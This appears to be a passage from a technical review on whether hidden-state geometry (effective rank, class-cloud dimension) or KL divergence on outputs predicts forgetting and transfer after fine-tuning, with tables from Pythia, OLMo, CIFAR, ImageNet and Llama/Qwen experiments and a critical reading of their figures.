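| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
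| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 21.9% | 31.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Every model scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on SciQ when it used only the ten directions with the most variance. Removing those ten directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Most of the information the models use for SciQ must therefore lie in directions with less variance.

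The experiment doesn't show that a higher effective rank is better. Suppose a model has two directions. The first holds 99 per cent of the variance and reflects the length of the question, while the second holds 1 per cent and separates right answers from wrong ones, which gives an effective rank of 1.06. Removing the first direction does no harm, and keeping only the first reduces the model to guessing. A second model that splits its variance equally between the same two directions has an effective rank of 2 and gives exactly the same results. Performance depends on whether the second direction is present and the output layer can use it.

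Removing ten leading directions slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six models, even though it probably raised their effective rank. In a cloud with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, removing the first direction raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 3, and the real spectra are also very uneven. The drop in accuracy is some evidence that evenness is not valuable in itself.

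The experiment's two tests also remove very different numbers of directions. Pythia-1B's representations have 2,048 dimensions, so keeping only the ten leading directions removes 2,038, while the opposite test removes only those ten. Any ten directions might be too few to choose among thousands of possible tokens. Keeping only the eleventh to twentieth directions would show whether the leading ten are unusually uninformative or whether ten is too few.

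These results all come from base models, so the results of Janapati and Ji and of Liu and colleagues are even weaker evidence that spread predicts the performance of fine-tuned models.

### Class clouds in image classifiers

The most systematic test of geometric predictors comes from image classification. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on in-distribution images that would predict failures out of distribution. They compare these measurements to medical markers such as cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

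The experiment used five kinds of network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Each kind was trained with two optimisers and, for each optimiser, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks correctly classified over 99 per cent of the training images and 88 to 95 per cent of the test images.

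The out-of-distribution test used different classes, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Chou and colleagues froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its last layer of features using labelled examples of the new classes, and measured the classifier's accuracy. This tests how useful the old features are for a new task, but does not measure forgetting.

Their main geometric measures describe the cloud of feature vectors for each class, including all weighted averages of those vectors. They start from how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Projecting the features onto fewer and fewer random dimensions eventually makes the clouds overlap. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which they remain separable at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are easier to separate. For $P$ classes,

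$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which each class varies, giving most weight to the points that matter for separating it from other classes. The effective radius $R$ is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses the variation within a class without making the classes easier to separate.

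Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower effective dimension $D$ and lower utility $\Psi$ on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though a smaller $D$ makes the training classes easier to separate. For two classes and $R = 1$, a network with $D = 10$ and $\Psi = 0.95$ has a critical number of 10.5, as does one with $D = 9$ and $\Psi = 0.855$. The two separate the training classes equally well, but the first should transfer better.

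The proposed explanation is overspecialisation. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass behind them can discard much of the information that distinguishes one cow from another, and some of that information may be useful for classes it has not seen.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly and inconsistently with transfer. The ordinary participation ratio, computed for each class and then averaged, was also a strong predictor of transfer, so the result does not depend on the more elaborate theory behind $D$ and $\Psi$.

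A higher dimension is a good sign only among trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension and transfer badly. The pattern also failed when the classes stayed the same but the images were degraded, for example by noise or fog. In those cases ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although not a reliable one.

### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

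For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 network architectures from the PyTorch library, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each, the second always with higher ImageNet accuracy. If one set's $D$ and $\Psi$ were both higher by more than the measurement error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then tested transfer to nine data sets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

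The geometric rule made a prediction for 126 comparisons and was right in 92 of them (73 per cent). The paper's text counts 15 architectures with a prediction, but its table lists 14, which fits the total of 126. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time, apparently across all 180 comparisons. The table below uses the 126 comparisons with a prediction.

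| Architectures | Comparisons | Geometric rule right | Higher ImageNet accuracy right | Always choosing the first set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional networks, rule favours first set | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 |
| WideResNet, rule favours second set | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Three vision transformers, rule favours first set | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 40 | 85 |

The last column makes the result look less impressive, because always choosing the first set, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The geometric rule was right only seven more times, and that gain came entirely from one architecture. The comparisons are also far from independent, since many of the second sets came from similar changes to the training recipe, such as stronger data augmentation. The rule correctly identified WideResNet as the exception, but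 that is a single case.

The results for the three vision transformers are the most relevant to fine-tuning. The first set of weights for each comes from adding a linear classifier for ImageNet to a frozen pretrained network, and the second from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered $D$ and $\Psi$ in all three, so the rule predicted worse transfer, but that prediction was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. In ViT-L, one of the three, $D$ fell from 9.56 to 6.49, yet accuracy rose from 45.5 to 55.8 per cent on aircraft and from 58.4 to 66.2 per cent on plant and animal species.

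Chou and colleagues also tried several other geometric measures, alone and in pairs. Their predictions were correct 62 to 76 per cent of the time, and some did slightly better than $D$ and $\Psi$. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on the flower and car data sets instead of keeping the networks frozen, both sets of weights reached similar final accuracy, although the first set sometimes learned faster at the start. Better feature geometry therefore seems to matter most when training cannot change the features.

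### Dimension within classes and over all text

Chou and colleagues find that low dimension predicts poor transfer in image classifiers, whereas Li and colleagues take a rise in effective rank during SFT as a sign of fragility. These findings need not conflict. The two measures can move in opposite directions in the same network, because the overall covariance includes the differences between class averages as well as the variation within classes.

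Both teams' warning signs can appear in the same network. Suppose the averages of ten classes lie along a single line, with a variance of 12 along it, and every class varies in four other directions with a variance of 1 in each. The effective rank is 4 within a class and 2.48 overall. Suppose training then moves the ten averages to equal distances from one another, which takes nine directions, and gives them a variance of 1 in each. It also reduces the variation within each class to one further direction with a variance of 1. The effective rank then falls to 1 within a class and rises to 10 overall.

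SFT might similarly make a language model's responses of one kind more alike while pushing different kinds further apart. The results in *Less is More* loosely fit this idea, since RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension fell on dialogues like the fine-tuning data and hardly changed on other text. Web pages have no class labels, but one could group hidden states by next token and measure the spread within each group.

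The tests of generalisation also differ. A new linear classifier can use any feature that the network has kept, even one that the original output layer did not use. The OLMo-2 models in the SFT experiment were tested on AlpacaFarm without a new classifier, so their loss could rise because of a change in style even if every useful feature was intact. We therefore cannot tell from either result what the other team's measure would have predicted in the same setting.

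### Predicting forgetting from output probabilities

A rival predictor ignores hidden states altogether. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

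If the base model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The prompts $x$ come only from the new task, so a developer can compute this number during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

Their main test was small. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on whether a digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally good. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure. The table gives the share of variation in forgetting that each curve explained.

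| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base to fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in activations, L1 and L2 distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Change in weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance and spectral norm | 0.58 each |

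When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, runs of SFT and reinforcement learning fell on one curve. The two methods had separate curves when activation distance was used instead, so the same amount of change in the hidden states went with different amounts of forgetting. The rank of the weight update did not predict forgetting, because every method produced a full-rank update.

A short calculation suggests why activation distance does worse. If fine-tuning changes the final hidden state by a small vector $\delta$, the token scores change by $W\delta$, and the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes, weighted by the token probabilities:

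$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(W\delta)_y\big].$$

Even a large $\delta$ adds nothing to the divergence if the output matrix maps it to zero or if it raises every score equally. Activation distance still counts these harmless movements. The formula covers only the new task's prompts, so it does not explain why movement on those prompts should damage other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say that this mechanism is still unknown.

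They did not test effective rank, spectral decay or subspace rotation, so their table does not show that KL divergence predicts better than those measures. They compared KL divergence with activations and weights only in the digit network. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, they reported an $R^2$ of 0.71 for KL divergence but no figure for activations.

In another experiment on the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues tested KL divergence more directly by using the correct distribution closest to the base model as the target for SFT. Suppose that, for an image of a four, the base model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.5 to odd digits in total. The closest correct distribution keeps the even labels in proportion, at 0.6 and 0.4, and its reverse KL divergence from the base model is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Always answering "8" is equally correct, but has a divergence of $\ln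 5 = 1.61$. The network trained on the closest correct distribution forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, so the SFT loss function need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, at least in this network.

They also compared four training methods on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B. Two trained the model on answers it had just generated, and the other two, SFT and SimPO, used fixed answers from elsewhere. SimPO is a relative of DPO that also compares a good response with a bad one but has no reference model. SFT and SimPO had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, and both moved the model further in KL divergence than the methods using its own answers. This is some evidence for grouping SFT with preference training on fixed data. DPO could behave differently, because its loss measures both responses against the reference model and $\beta$ limits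 how far the model needs to move.

### A weaker correlation in other language models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), a different team from both groups named Chen above, checked the KL prediction on two more language models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), using either reinforcement learning (a form of RLVR) or one of two versions of SFT. One version of SFT used correct answers that the model itself had given before training, and the other used correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They then measured the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training.

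| Model and training task | SFT on own answers: drop, KL | SFT on larger model's answers: drop, KL | RLVR: drop, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1,254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
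| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

RLVR had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the larger divergence went with the larger drop in only two of the six rows. The correlation is 0.52 over all 18 runs (a linear $R^2$ of 0.27) and about 0.37 over the 12 SFT runs alone. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from telling RLVR apart from SFT, which a developer can do without measuring divergence.

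Pooling the tasks may make the correlation look weaker than it is within any one task. The divergences on Countdown are far larger than those on MMLU, probably because each response's divergence is summed over its tokens. A change of 0.05 per token gives 10 over 200 tokens, while 0.3 per token gives only 6 over 20. In Llama, RLVR on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on MMLU had a smaller divergence and lost about 30 points. So even if KL divergence is useful for comparing runs on one task, no single value can mark where forgetting begins across tasks. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

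The results for SFT on the model's own answers are also a problem for the theory. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers from a model's samples gives the distribution of correct answers closest to the model's own, measured by reverse KL divergence. SFT on those answers should therefore cause little divergence and little loss of accuracy on other tasks. In Qwen, the divergence after such training on MMLU was only 3.0, but accuracy on other tasks still fell by 14 points. In Llama, the divergence was large. A likely reason is that the proof concerns the ideal distribution, while SFT trains repeatedly on a few samples from it and can keep raising their probability after the model has learned the task.

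Chen and colleagues found much less forgetting when they generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. Removing the explicit KL penalty from RLVR usually made little difference, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Their simulations with simple bell curves suggest that the advantage of training on samples from the current model has limits, because it also caused forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already produced.
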